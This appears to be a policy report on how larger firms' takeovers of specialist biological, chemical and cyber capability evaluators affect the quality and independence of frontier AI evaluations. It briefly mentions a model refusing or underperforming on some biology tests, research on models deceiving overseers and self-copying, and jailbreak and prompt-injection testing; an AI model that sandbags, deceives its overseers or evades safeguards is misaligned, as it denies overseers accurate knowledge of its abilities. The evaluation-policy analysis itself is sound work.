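# How the takeover of specialist dangerous-capability evaluators by large firms affects the quality of AI evaluations

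## What does a dangerous-capability evaluator do, and what makes its work good?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model can give serious help with grave harm, in practice mostly making biological or chemical weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to decide how tightly to guard it. They publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

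Some of this testing needs people with rare knowledge, such as virologists who can tell a workable laboratory protocol from one that only looks right. Developers have therefore turned to specialist evaluators, which are outside organisations that mainly do this testing. There are few of them, and larger firms have bought several since 2024, a process called consolidation in this report. Whether consolidation makes the tests better or worse depends on what makes a test good, which is easiest to see by following one test from start to finish.

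### One biological evaluation, from threat to system card

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's safety framework. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

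In April 2026, Anthropic ran an uplift trial of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to assess the known-weapons threat. An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it. The participants, PhD-level biologists with no weapons or biodefence background, had to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic considered this task representative of the knowledge needed to work with catastrophic agents. Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical-failure gates, errors that would each make the whole procedure fail.

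The participants used a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, because a refusal in a test looks just like an inability. This version came from an earlier snapshot of the training run, since human trials take longer than automated ones. Anthropic relied on the automated scores to argue that the snapshot and the model released to customers had comparable abilities.

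Twelve people worked with Mythos Preview, ten with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and six with only the internet, for 16 hours each. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. In another five runs, the model worked alone as an agent and averaged 4.0.

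So the model helped, but not enough to reach the threshold. However, the groups had only six to twelve people each, and Anthropic stressed that even a perfect protocol is a long way from producing a virus. Other results in the same card were less reassuring. Anthropic had asked more than a dozen experts to red-team the model, or probe it as an adversary would. Their median grade for uplift was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which Anthropic counts as a meaningful signal of CB-1 ability. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long automated virology tasks, above the threshold of 0.80.

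Someone has to weigh such results against each other without a formula. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not yet at the CB-2 level. By September it was writing of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it would apply the matching safeguards anyway. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that this makes CB-2 the threshold now in question. That threshold is less clear. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not crossed CB-2, but asked what kind of higher number would have counted as crossing it. Anthropic had specified in April that, for the expert panel, a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to award the top grade, but it has given no such criterion for the evidence as a whole.

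The public sees only a few pages of this work, and often a single sentence of judgement. Because so little is published, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, under which developers would disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how they used the result in their decisions.

### How chemical and cyber tests differ

Chemical testing relies more on the opinions of a few people. The automated weapons tests in Anthropic's April and September cards all concern biology. Anthropic used two experts to evaluate Mythos Preview on chemical weapons. For Mythos 5.1, it reported that two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a score of 0. With so few experts, the finding depends a good deal on who they are.

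In cyber testing, a computer can often score the results, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for OpenAI's model on three types of attack task. The model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol; 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%; and 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Once a model scores 100%, the same test cannot measure further improvement, so evaluators have to rely on expert judgement. Irregular judged that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

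### Who does the testing

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and internal teams do much of this work at other developers too, but the tests often come from outside organisations. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the two long virology tasks with Anthropic, the consultancy Deloitte and a firm called Signature Science. It also wrote the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio says the test has 322 questions on practical laboratory knowledge. Human experts average 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. OpenAI worked similarly in 2024, when it wrote questions and marking rubrics for its evaluation of GPT-4o with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with national-security experience of dangerous biological agents. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer the questions with help from either the internet or the model.

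A contracted evaluator goes further and carries out a specified piece of testing for the developer, who then writes it up. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Deloitte supplied an external red team of biological defence specialists alongside the internal one. In the system card, Anthropic summarised the Deloitte panel's view in a few lines, reporting that the panel thought the model was more capable overall than Mythos Preview, with better realism and self-critique.

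An invited evaluator gets access to a model before release, picks its own tests and publishes its own report, as SecureBio has done for OpenAI. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than any human expert on all four of the organisation's knowledge tests. SecureBio also ran three tests of multi-step work, and its scientists manually questioned a version of the model without safeguards. Readers can compare these results with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in which the company treats the model as High capability in biological and chemical risk. An evaluator's own report can also include caveats that a developer's summary might omit. In its report on the earlier GPT-5.5, SecureBio mentions that the human experts often answered only a subset of the questions.

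An embedded evaluator works within the developer, with access close to an employee's. This arrangement is the newest and least settled. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture for this role. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive.

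These labels describe an evaluator's position but not its task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three tasks: checking a developer's own work, testing the model by independent methods, and lending the developer extra expertise or staff. An outside firm that only lends expertise has not tested the developer's claims, even if its name appears in the system card.

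Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, draws another distinction, between producing facts about a model and analysing existing evidence. He says dangerous-capability evaluations produce facts, and that their conclusions rest partly on material the evaluator withholds. Evaluators have a good reason to withhold it, since a detailed set of questions and answers on making a pathogen would itself be dangerous to publish. But as a result, outsiders mostly cannot redo the test and have to trust whoever ran it.

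### Finding a problem and reporting it

Investors have long been in the same position with company accounts, which they cannot audit for themselves. Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, gave the definition of a good audit that accounting researchers still use: the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list it as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, by DeFond and Zhang, equates quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting is good. That is broader, but it does not separate an auditor's skill from its honesty. DeAngelo's does, and it carries over to AI directly:

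evaluation quality = P(finds a real problem) × P(reports it, once found)

The first probability depends mostly on the evaluator's competence. It rises with better experts, harder and more realistic tasks, more time and fuller access to the model. It falls when a test goes wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic found that even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and an evaluator who mistook those refusals for inability would have underrated the model.

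The second probability, candour, depends largely on the evaluator's independence. An independent evaluator can risk displeasing the developer and has editorial control, the right to decide what its report says and whether to publish it. Outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that access to non-public information usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

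Brundage and colleagues ask auditors for both independence and deep expertise, and rightly treat them as separate requirements. A developer's own staff may know a model better than anyone but be badly placed to criticise it in public, while an academic with access only to the public version is free to criticise it but may find very little. The chance that a problem becomes public is the chance that the evaluator finds it multiplied by the chance that they then report it, so a high value for one helps very little if the other is close to zero.

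An invented example shows how a takeover could pull them in opposite directions. Suppose a small specialist evaluator finds 50% of the real problems in the models it tests and reports 90% of those it finds. A large firm buys it and adds staff, computing power and better access, so that it now finds 70%. But the new owner has more business with the developers to protect, and the reporting rate drops to 60%. For every 100 real problems:

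| | Found | Reported | Found but not reported | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| After the takeover | 70 | 42 | 28 | 30 |

Quality falls from 0.45 to 0.42, although the evaluator has become much better at detecting dangerous capabilities. To break even, the firm would need a reporting rate of 0.45 / 0.7, or about 64%. For quality not to fall after a takeover, the new reporting rate must be at least the old reporting rate multiplied by the old detection rate and divided by the new one. Here, a 40% relative gain in detection offsets a relative drop in reporting of up to about 29%.

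The figures are made up, and the real ones are unknown. The product doesn't show who receives the report. The evaluator may have told the developer privately about the 28 unreported problems in the table. If the developer then fixed them, the public is safer than the 0.42 suggests, though no better informed. If it did not, nobody outside is in a position to object. The product also counts every problem equally, so an evaluator could report 60% of its findings by passing on all the minor ones and withholding those that might delay a release. The two probabilities are less separate than the formula suggests, because an evaluator that wants to avoid bad news can test less thoroughly and so find nothing it would need to withhold.

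DeAngelo's definition also doesn't count false alarms, so an evaluator that declared every model dangerous would score a perfect 1. False alarms are a practical problem in AI testing, as one of SecureBio's tests shows. Companies that make DNA to order check the orders for dangerous sequences, and the test measures whether a model can design fragments that get past this screening and still assemble into a virus. Anthropic warned in September that the automatic scoring could reject some valid approaches, which would miss a danger, and pass some designs that would never yield a working virus, which would raise a false alarm. Anthropic intends to drop the test.

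False alarms can outnumber true ones when real dangers are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 models in 100 have a dangerous ability, and that an evaluator of quality 0.45 also wrongly flags one in ten of the harmless models. It would raise four or five true alarms and nine false ones. The false alarms would lead developers to restrict useful biology and security work needlessly, and would give them a fair excuse to doubt the next warning.

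## Which specialist evaluators have been bought, and by whom?

Since April 2024, larger firms have bought or agreed to buy at least six organisations that test AI systems. Gryphon Scientific and Faculty had helped developers check frontier models, and Haize Labs had red-teamed for developers. The other three, Promptfoo, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode, mainly test the AI products that ordinary businesses build or use, so their sale matters much less to whether anyone would notice that a new model was dangerous.

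| Target | Buyer | Date | Price, if known | What it tested | For whom | Where the team or product went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Scientific | Deloitte | 29 April 2024 | – | Biological and chemical risks, including those from AI | Governments and companies, including OpenAI | Deloitte's US government practice |
| Faculty | Accenture | Agreed January 2026, completed March 2026 | – | Safety of models before release | Anthropic and OpenAI | Accenture, with Faculty's chief executive as chief technology officer |
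| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced 9 March 2026 | – | Security of business AI applications | Businesses, including over a quarter of the Fortune 500 | OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building AI agents |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | – | Security and compliance of business AI | Businesses | Anaconda's platform for building AI software |
| Haize Labs | Beacon | 17 September 2026 | – | Safeguards and reliability of AI systems | Frontier developers and large enterprises | Beacon's new applied AI research group |
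| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Announced 2 November 2026 | Reportedly $95 million | Weaknesses of models and agents under attack | Businesses deploying AI | CrowdStrike's Falcon security platform |

Three of the buyers announced their deals before completing them. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo was subject to the usual closing conditions (OpenAI, 2026). According to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026), CrowdStrike expects to complete the Dreadnode purchase in the last quarter of its 2027 financial year. Accenture (2026) confirmed on 16 March that its purchase of Faculty had closed.

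Few of the prices are public. Accenture did not disclose what it paid for Faculty, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture*. The $95 million price for Dreadnode comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Otto cites. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives a reported valuation of $86 million from July 2025. Neither figure measures the value of dangerous-capability testing, because Dreadnode and Promptfoo mainly test business applications.

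### Which deals affect dangerous-capability testing

The clearest case is Deloitte's purchase of substantially all of Gryphon's assets. Gryphon had spent two decades advising governments and companies on the risks of new technologies, mainly in biology, before it worked with OpenAI on the GPT-4o evaluation. Deloitte (2024) credited it with particular expertise in how AI changes biological and chemical threats. Gryphon's scientists, programmers and policy staff moved to Deloitte, and the work continued in some form, since Deloitte was supplying red-teamers to Anthropic two years after the purchase.

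Faculty also belongs in this group, though evaluation was only one of its businesses. It checked the safety of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, according to Tech.eu. It also advised companies on AI strategy, sold software that drug companies such as Novartis use to plan clinical trials, and worked with the British government on AI for lesson plans and homework marking. Accenture took on more than 400 people when it bought Faculty, and a deal of that size could easily have gone ahead even if Faculty had never tested a frontier model.

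Haize Labs is a borderline case. Dina (2026) reports in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* that Leonard Tang started the company in 2024, and that it worked with frontier developers on red-teaming and safeguards while selling an evaluation and monitoring platform to large enterprises. Testing safeguards means trying to make a model do something it should refuse, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model could do if it didn't refuse. The two are related, because a dangerous ability does more harm when users can easily get at it, but a team may be very good at testing safeguards without having the virologists it would need to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

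Promptfoo's software simulates attacks on applications that companies have built on top of language models. These attacks include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). A bank could use such a tool to check whether its customer-service assistant leaks account details, but the result would not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. Enkrypt AI is a similar case. Anaconda bought it to add security, governance and compliance to a platform for business software, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

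It is less clear whether Dreadnode counts as a dangerous-capability evaluator. Its platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, ranks the weaknesses by severity and matches them to common security standards. Otto mentions no frontier developer among Dreadnode's clients, and CrowdStrike (2026) presents the product as a way for companies to fix weaknesses before they deploy AI, which suggests that it tests business applications. But people who can automate attacks on AI systems have much of the skill needed for cyber evaluations, so the sale may still reduce the number of outside experts a developer could hire.

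The six deals in the table are not a complete list of takeovers in AI security, which is a much larger industry than testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. The table leaves out other deals of the business kind, such as CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Fiddler AI, which monitors AI agents, on the same day it agreed to buy Dreadnode. The *Wall Street Journal* put Fiddler's price at $400 million, more than four times Dreadnode's. A year earlier, CrowdStrike (2025) had announced its purchase of Pangea, which secures companies' use of AI.

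OpenAI's possible purchase of Trail of Bits would matter more than most of these deals. OpenAI had begun discussing it by October 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*, but neither company appears to have announced an outcome by early December. Trail of Bits finds and fixes security flaws in open-source software. It was already among the first recipients of OpenAI's $10 million programme of free model use, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*. The British government had also picked it as a partner in 2023, while setting up a team to evaluate frontier models. If the purchase went through, a developer would own a cyber specialist that a government had chosen to help it understand the risks of such models. Other developers would also have to decide whether to let a competitor's subsidiary examine theirs.

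### Who the buyers are, and why they bought

Of the evaluators that have been bought, the two with the clearest record of testing frontier models went to Deloitte and Accenture. Both consultancies sell advice and technical work to governments and large companies, many of which are now deciding how to use AI. Accenture has since also become an evaluator inside Anthropic.

CrowdStrike is a security vendor with other ties to the AI industry. It builds its own security models, called SafeMind, one designed to attack and one to defend. CrowdStrike says it builds them on Nvidia's open Nemotron models, so it is not a frontier developer in the sense that OpenAI is. Part of its business also depends on frontier developers because, according to CrowdStrike, its Project QuiltWorks service uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic to look for weaknesses in customers' systems.

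OpenAI is the only developer among the buyers, and Beacon is the only holding company. Beacon owns 45 software firms with customers in fields such as recreation, utilities and manufacturing. Anaconda sells software tools to companies that build with AI, so its reason for buying was closest to CrowdStrike's.

This sorting matters because the kind of owner determines who else the evaluator has to keep happy:

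| Kind of buyer | Buyer and target | Possible conflict when testing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Deloitte (Gryphon), Accenture (Faculty) | The developer may also be a client or business partner of the owner |
| Security vendor | CrowdStrike (Dreadnode) | The owner may rely on the developer's models in its own products |
| Developer | OpenAI (Promptfoo) | The owner would be testing itself or a competitor |
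| Holding company | Beacon (Haize Labs) | Few obvious ties, but little reason to keep doing the work |
| Software vendor | Anaconda (Enkrypt AI) | The owner may sell tools that run on the developer's models |

These are possibilities that follow from each owner's business, and nothing public shows that any of them has changed a finding. They are also rather remote for Promptfoo and Enkrypt AI, since testing frontier models was neither company's main work.

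The buyers' reasons had little to do with such tests. Accenture bought Faculty as part of an effort to recast itself as a leader in AI, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). It also got Faculty's Frontier software, which combines a company's data to help managers make decisions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to help corporate customers reduce the risks of deploying its agents. Alspach's *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike expected its purchases to improve both SafeMind and Falcon, the platform it sells to customers.

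Deloitte came closest to buying an evaluator for its evaluations. It gave Gryphon's AI safety work some emphasis in its announcement, but talked mostly about federal health agencies, laboratory safety and preparing for epidemics. The announcement ends with a standard notice that Deloitte may be unable to sell certain services to "attest clients", the companies whose accounts it audits. This restriction comes from public accounting rules that protect the independence of its financial audits, and was not written with AI evaluations in mind.

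So the buyers mostly wanted people and tools they could use to serve more customers. Evaluation quality could improve if a buyer pays for better tests out of its other income. But a buyer could also let the evaluation work shrink and still keep what it bought the company for.

Haize Labs is an extreme example of this. Its team now forms Beacon's research group, and Tang is in charge of the AI system that Beacon installs across the companies it owns. Beacon says these companies serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, "from campgrounds to construction companies". If the team has stopped testing frontier models, as its new job suggests, the loss is on the detection side of the formula, because the team would no longer have findings about developers that it could be pressed to withhold.

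### Why the owners sold

Owners rarely explain in full why they sold, and their stated reasons usually appear in a press release written with the buyer. Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's founder, said Deloitte would help the company further its mission. Ian Webster of Promptfoo said joining OpenAI would speed up its work. These statements may be sincere, but a founder who sold only for the money would probably say much the same.

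Tang said that the Fortune 500 would have plenty of AI and that the harder problem was making it useful to businesses in the rest of the economy. That is a reason to leave the market for testing frontier models, where Haize Labs had started. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, said that clients now wanted to reinvent their whole business and that Faculty and Accenture, which had already been working together since 2023, could support them from start to finish.

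Investors are another likely reason for these sales. Venture funds normally get their money back when a company is sold or lists its shares, so an evaluator that accepts their money may have a new owner within some years. Faculty had raised about £40 million, £30 million of it from the Apax Digital Fund in 2021, and Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million. Such investors have a reason to accept a good offer regardless of how the sale would affect the company's safety work.

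Market size probably matters too. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they do much of their testing themselves. Thousands of businesses use those models and need to know whether their own applications are secure, so an evaluator that wants to grow will tend to move towards business customers. That makes it attractive to the large firms that already sell to them. This would explain why every target except Gryphon was selling software to businesses by the time it was bought. Gryphon's large customer was government, and Deloitte had one of the biggest practices serving government.

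The form of payment can also tie people to the buyer. CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash and partly in its own shares, which it will hand over in stages as conditions are met. Staged share payments are common in technology takeovers and give staff a reason to stay, but they also give evaluators a personal stake in the new owner's share price.

### Growing without a takeover

An evaluator that remains a separate company can face many of the same pressures as one that has been bought. The largest example is Alice, an Israeli firm formerly called ActiveFence. It spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet and now uses that archive to red-team models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release. In August 2026 it raised $140 million, bringing its total funding to $280 million (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*).

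Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg that the company was worth close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers put the figure at $700 million to $800 million. Its investors are more relevant to its independence than its valuation is. Apax Digital, which had backed Faculty, led the funding round and will take a seat on Alice's board. Bloomberg and the Israeli press also named Samsung Electronics and SentinelOne as investors, though Alice's announcement mentioned neither. SentinelOne is a security vendor that sells to many of the same customers as Alice. A minority investor has much less power than an owner, but a board member whose fund will eventually want to sell its stake can still influence which clients the company pursues.

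Outsiders learn little about commercial testing. Schwartz, for example, would not tell Bloomberg which models Alice had tested, citing confidentiality. Someone reading a model's system card therefore cannot find out from Alice whether it tested that model or what it found.

Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release. It also runs the Arena, a public website where people compete for prizes by getting models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Arena's largest contest so far offered $300,000 and was sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Developers were thus paying for attacks on models like their own. They have good reason to want those attacks to succeed in a contest first, where they can learn from them, but that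 isn't a reason to publish the results. In Gray Swan's private arenas, where contestants sometimes attack models without safeguards, contestants have to sign nondisclosure agreements.

Alice and Gray Swan also mostly test safeguards. Irregular's work is closer to testing for dangerous capabilities, since it measures what models can do in cyberattacks. It too has outside investors, and in 2025 it raised $80 million in funding led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, now sells a product for monitoring AI agents.

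Such products could make an evaluator more candid by giving it income that doesn't depend on the developers it tests. They could also draw its best people away from evaluation, as growing business sales can at a company that has been taken over. Ownership is therefore only a rough guide to independence. Irregular and Gray Swan have no parent company with other contracts to protect, but developers are still among their most important customers.

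### Who remains independent

No larger firm appears to have bought the non-profit evaluators METR, SecureBio or Transluce. METR measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave and uses them in its own evaluations. SecureBio tests biological capabilities and is the only one of the three that specialises in a weapons-related field. Some of the best-known outside evaluators in cyber testing, such as Irregular, are companies with investors.

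A list from 2023 gives some idea of how much has changed. When the British government began building its team to test frontier models, it announced nine early partners, which techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* names:

| Partner in 2023 | Kind of organisation | Change of ownership since |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Scientific | Company | Deloitte bought its assets in 2024 |
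| Faculty | Company | Accenture bought it in 2026 |
| Trail of Bits | Company | Early talks with OpenAI in 2026, no announced deal |
| Advai | Company | None known |
| ARC Evals, now METR | Non-profit | None known |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | None known |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit | None known |
| RAND | Non-profit | None known |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | None known |

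Two of the four companies now belong to consultancies, and a third has discussed a sale to a developer. None of the five non-profits appears to have been taken over. This difference is easy to explain, because a non-profit has no shareholders who can sell it or who expect a return. But nine organisations are too few to support a general rule, and not all of them mainly do evaluations.

Although METR is a non-profit, it had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before the partnership, testing whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, according to the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*. Like any outside evaluator, it needed the developers' permission to test models before release. A large firm can still get a non-profit's expertise by hiring its staff one at a time, at salaries the non-profit may be unable to match.

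## What happens to scarce biological, chemical and cyber expertise inside a large firm?

An evaluator's ability to find a dangerous capability depends on a few experts. MCNAIR estimates that the human-run tests behind Anthropic's chemical and biological judgement of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten. A large firm that buys an evaluator becomes the employer of such experts. It can give them better resources, but it can also assign them to other work, and they can leave.

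### Why the expertise is scarce

Much of what a laboratory scientist knows is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), on how AI might help scientists with physical work, gives everyday examples. One scientist described dropping a pipette while holding something else, and having to put that down before picking up and replacing the pipette. Another said that planning a whole experiment depends on knowing the layout of one's own laboratory. In an evaluation, someone who has done a procedure is more likely to notice why a written protocol for it would fail.

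Researchers disagree about how much a lack of tacit knowledge still holds back a novice who has an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised laboratory trial in which participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the trial had 153 participants, and access to models did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks. But the same review cites a later analysis, according to which the tacit barrier is overstated, and a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Repeating it with current models would again require scarce laboratory scientists.

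Knowledge of past weapons programmes is rarer still. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, and Russia officially closed the Soviet one in 1992, so few people with first-hand experience are still working. An ordinary career in biology doesn't provide the same knowledge. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a US Senate forum that some stages of a biological attack involve topics on which even experienced scientists would have no formal training.

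Some of this knowledge is classified, which further limits who can use it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, say that private firms struggle to work with classified material at scale and cannot use the most sensitive material. They also warn against overestimating the problem, because much biological testing needs no clearance. For example, an evaluator can measure how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods. Even for such tests, a developer needs partners it can trust to keep dangerous questions and results secure.

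Cyber expertise is scarce for a different reason. Many people know how to attack computer systems, and they can practise legally on test networks. But banks, security vendors, intelligence agencies and AI developers all compete for the best of them, and a small evaluator may be unable to match the pay. An evaluator of biological risks can struggle to find another specialist even when it has the money to hire one.

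### Gryphon's early work for AI developers

Gryphon's first AI project shows what these people contribute. In February 2023, the company began red-teaming Anthropic's models at Anthropic's request. According to Casagrande, the team had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge gaps someone would have to fill to make a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary.

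The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical questions nearly always. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with that virus at a postdoctoral level. A tester without that background would have had trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones that sounded plausible.

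Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, from July 2023, almost certainly describes the same project, though it does not name the experts. The experts spent more than 150 hours with the model over six months, or about six hours a week. Anthropic gave them a secure connection to a version without its usual monitoring and enforcement tools. Anthropic concluded that the model's effect on a bad actor's efforts was probably small but growing fairly fast, and that the risk could become real within two to three years. The project also led to safeguards, including training changes that reduced harmful answers.

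To see how quickly the danger was growing, Gryphon then tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, with the developers' help. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande said that if the team had done its study a year earlier, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low.

Red-teaming could not show whether a model helped more than a search engine would. To find out, the research organisation RAND worked with Gryphon on an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational parts of the plan, but not on the scientific parts. Casagrande called the result preliminary because so few teams took part, and said the lack of large comparisons was a major shortcoming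 of the work so far.

For a second Anthropic project, Gryphon also held workshops with more than 20 outside biosecurity experts to decide which kinds of misuse developers most needed to prevent. A firm that buys an evaluator gets its staff and methods, but no contract with outsiders like these, who may have come because they knew and trusted the people running the workshops.

### Governments buy from the same pool

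Governments need this expertise to check what developers tell them. The British government's AI taskforce, which had Gryphon and Faculty among its partners in 2023, grew into what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). These are some of the contracts for chemical and biological testing, and closely related work, that the government awarded between January 2024 and February 2025:

| Awarded | Work | Supplier | Value | Bids |
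|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Tests of biological knowledge | Ginkgo Bioworks | £289,800 | 1 |
| January 2024 | Automated tests of dangerous knowledge | Signature Science | £148,897 | Direct award |
| January 2024 | Biological tests of models with tools | FutureHouse | £235,084 | Direct award |
| July 2024 | Automated chemical and biological tests | Deloitte | £400,000 | 4 |
| August 2024 | Uplift trial in a laboratory | Imperial College Projects | £210,281 | 2 |
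| February 2025 | Test questions, expert grading and support for uplift trials | Deloitte | £950,000 | 3 |

The UK government often had little choice of supplier. It held no competition for the first contract because only Ginkgo could provide the service, according to the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Automated Benchmarking and Red Line Knowledge Identification (Bio)* (2024). Contracts Finder (2024), a government register, lists the award to Signature Science and has a separate notice for FutureHouse. Only two suppliers bid for the laboratory trial described in *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By contrast, 18 suppliers, 13 of them small or medium-sized, bid for the contract in DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Its value of up to £5 million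 must have attracted some of them, but the difference suggests that cyber testers are easier to find.

Deloitte won about 60% of the money in the table. Its first award, recorded in DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), came nine weeks after it bought Gryphon. The larger award, described in DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), required it to write questions and marking rubrics, and to provide experts to answer some questions and grade others. Deloitte was doing similar work for a developer at about the same time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), it graded an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

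There is not enough evidence to credit these contracts to Gryphon's scientists. The contracts went to Deloitte's British firm, while Gryphon's staff had joined its American government practice, and DSIT did not name the people who would do the work. Deloitte also expected to subcontract 9% of the larger contract, for laboratory studies, so it needed outside help despite its size.

The American government uses some of the same suppliers as AI developers. In August 2025 it chose five suppliers for chemical and biological evaluations, under agreements worth up to $3 million, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). Three of them, Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science, also helped write the long virology tasks that Anthropic uses. Faculty, which has checked models for developers, also won a British government contract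 to study how attackers might get past safeguards, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024).

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' own staff and contractors (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). A government that checks a developer's results may therefore be relying on some of the same people as the developer. A large firm that buys an evaluator gains control over which customers get the experts' time, without adding anyone to the pool. If those experts leave or move to other work, governments and developers can lose them at the same time.

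### What a large owner can add

Money would solve some of the problems Casagrande described. Trials are still often too small to support firm conclusions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection says the result was not statistically significant. An evaluator with a rich owner could recruit more participants, or pay for laboratory work before a developer commissions it.

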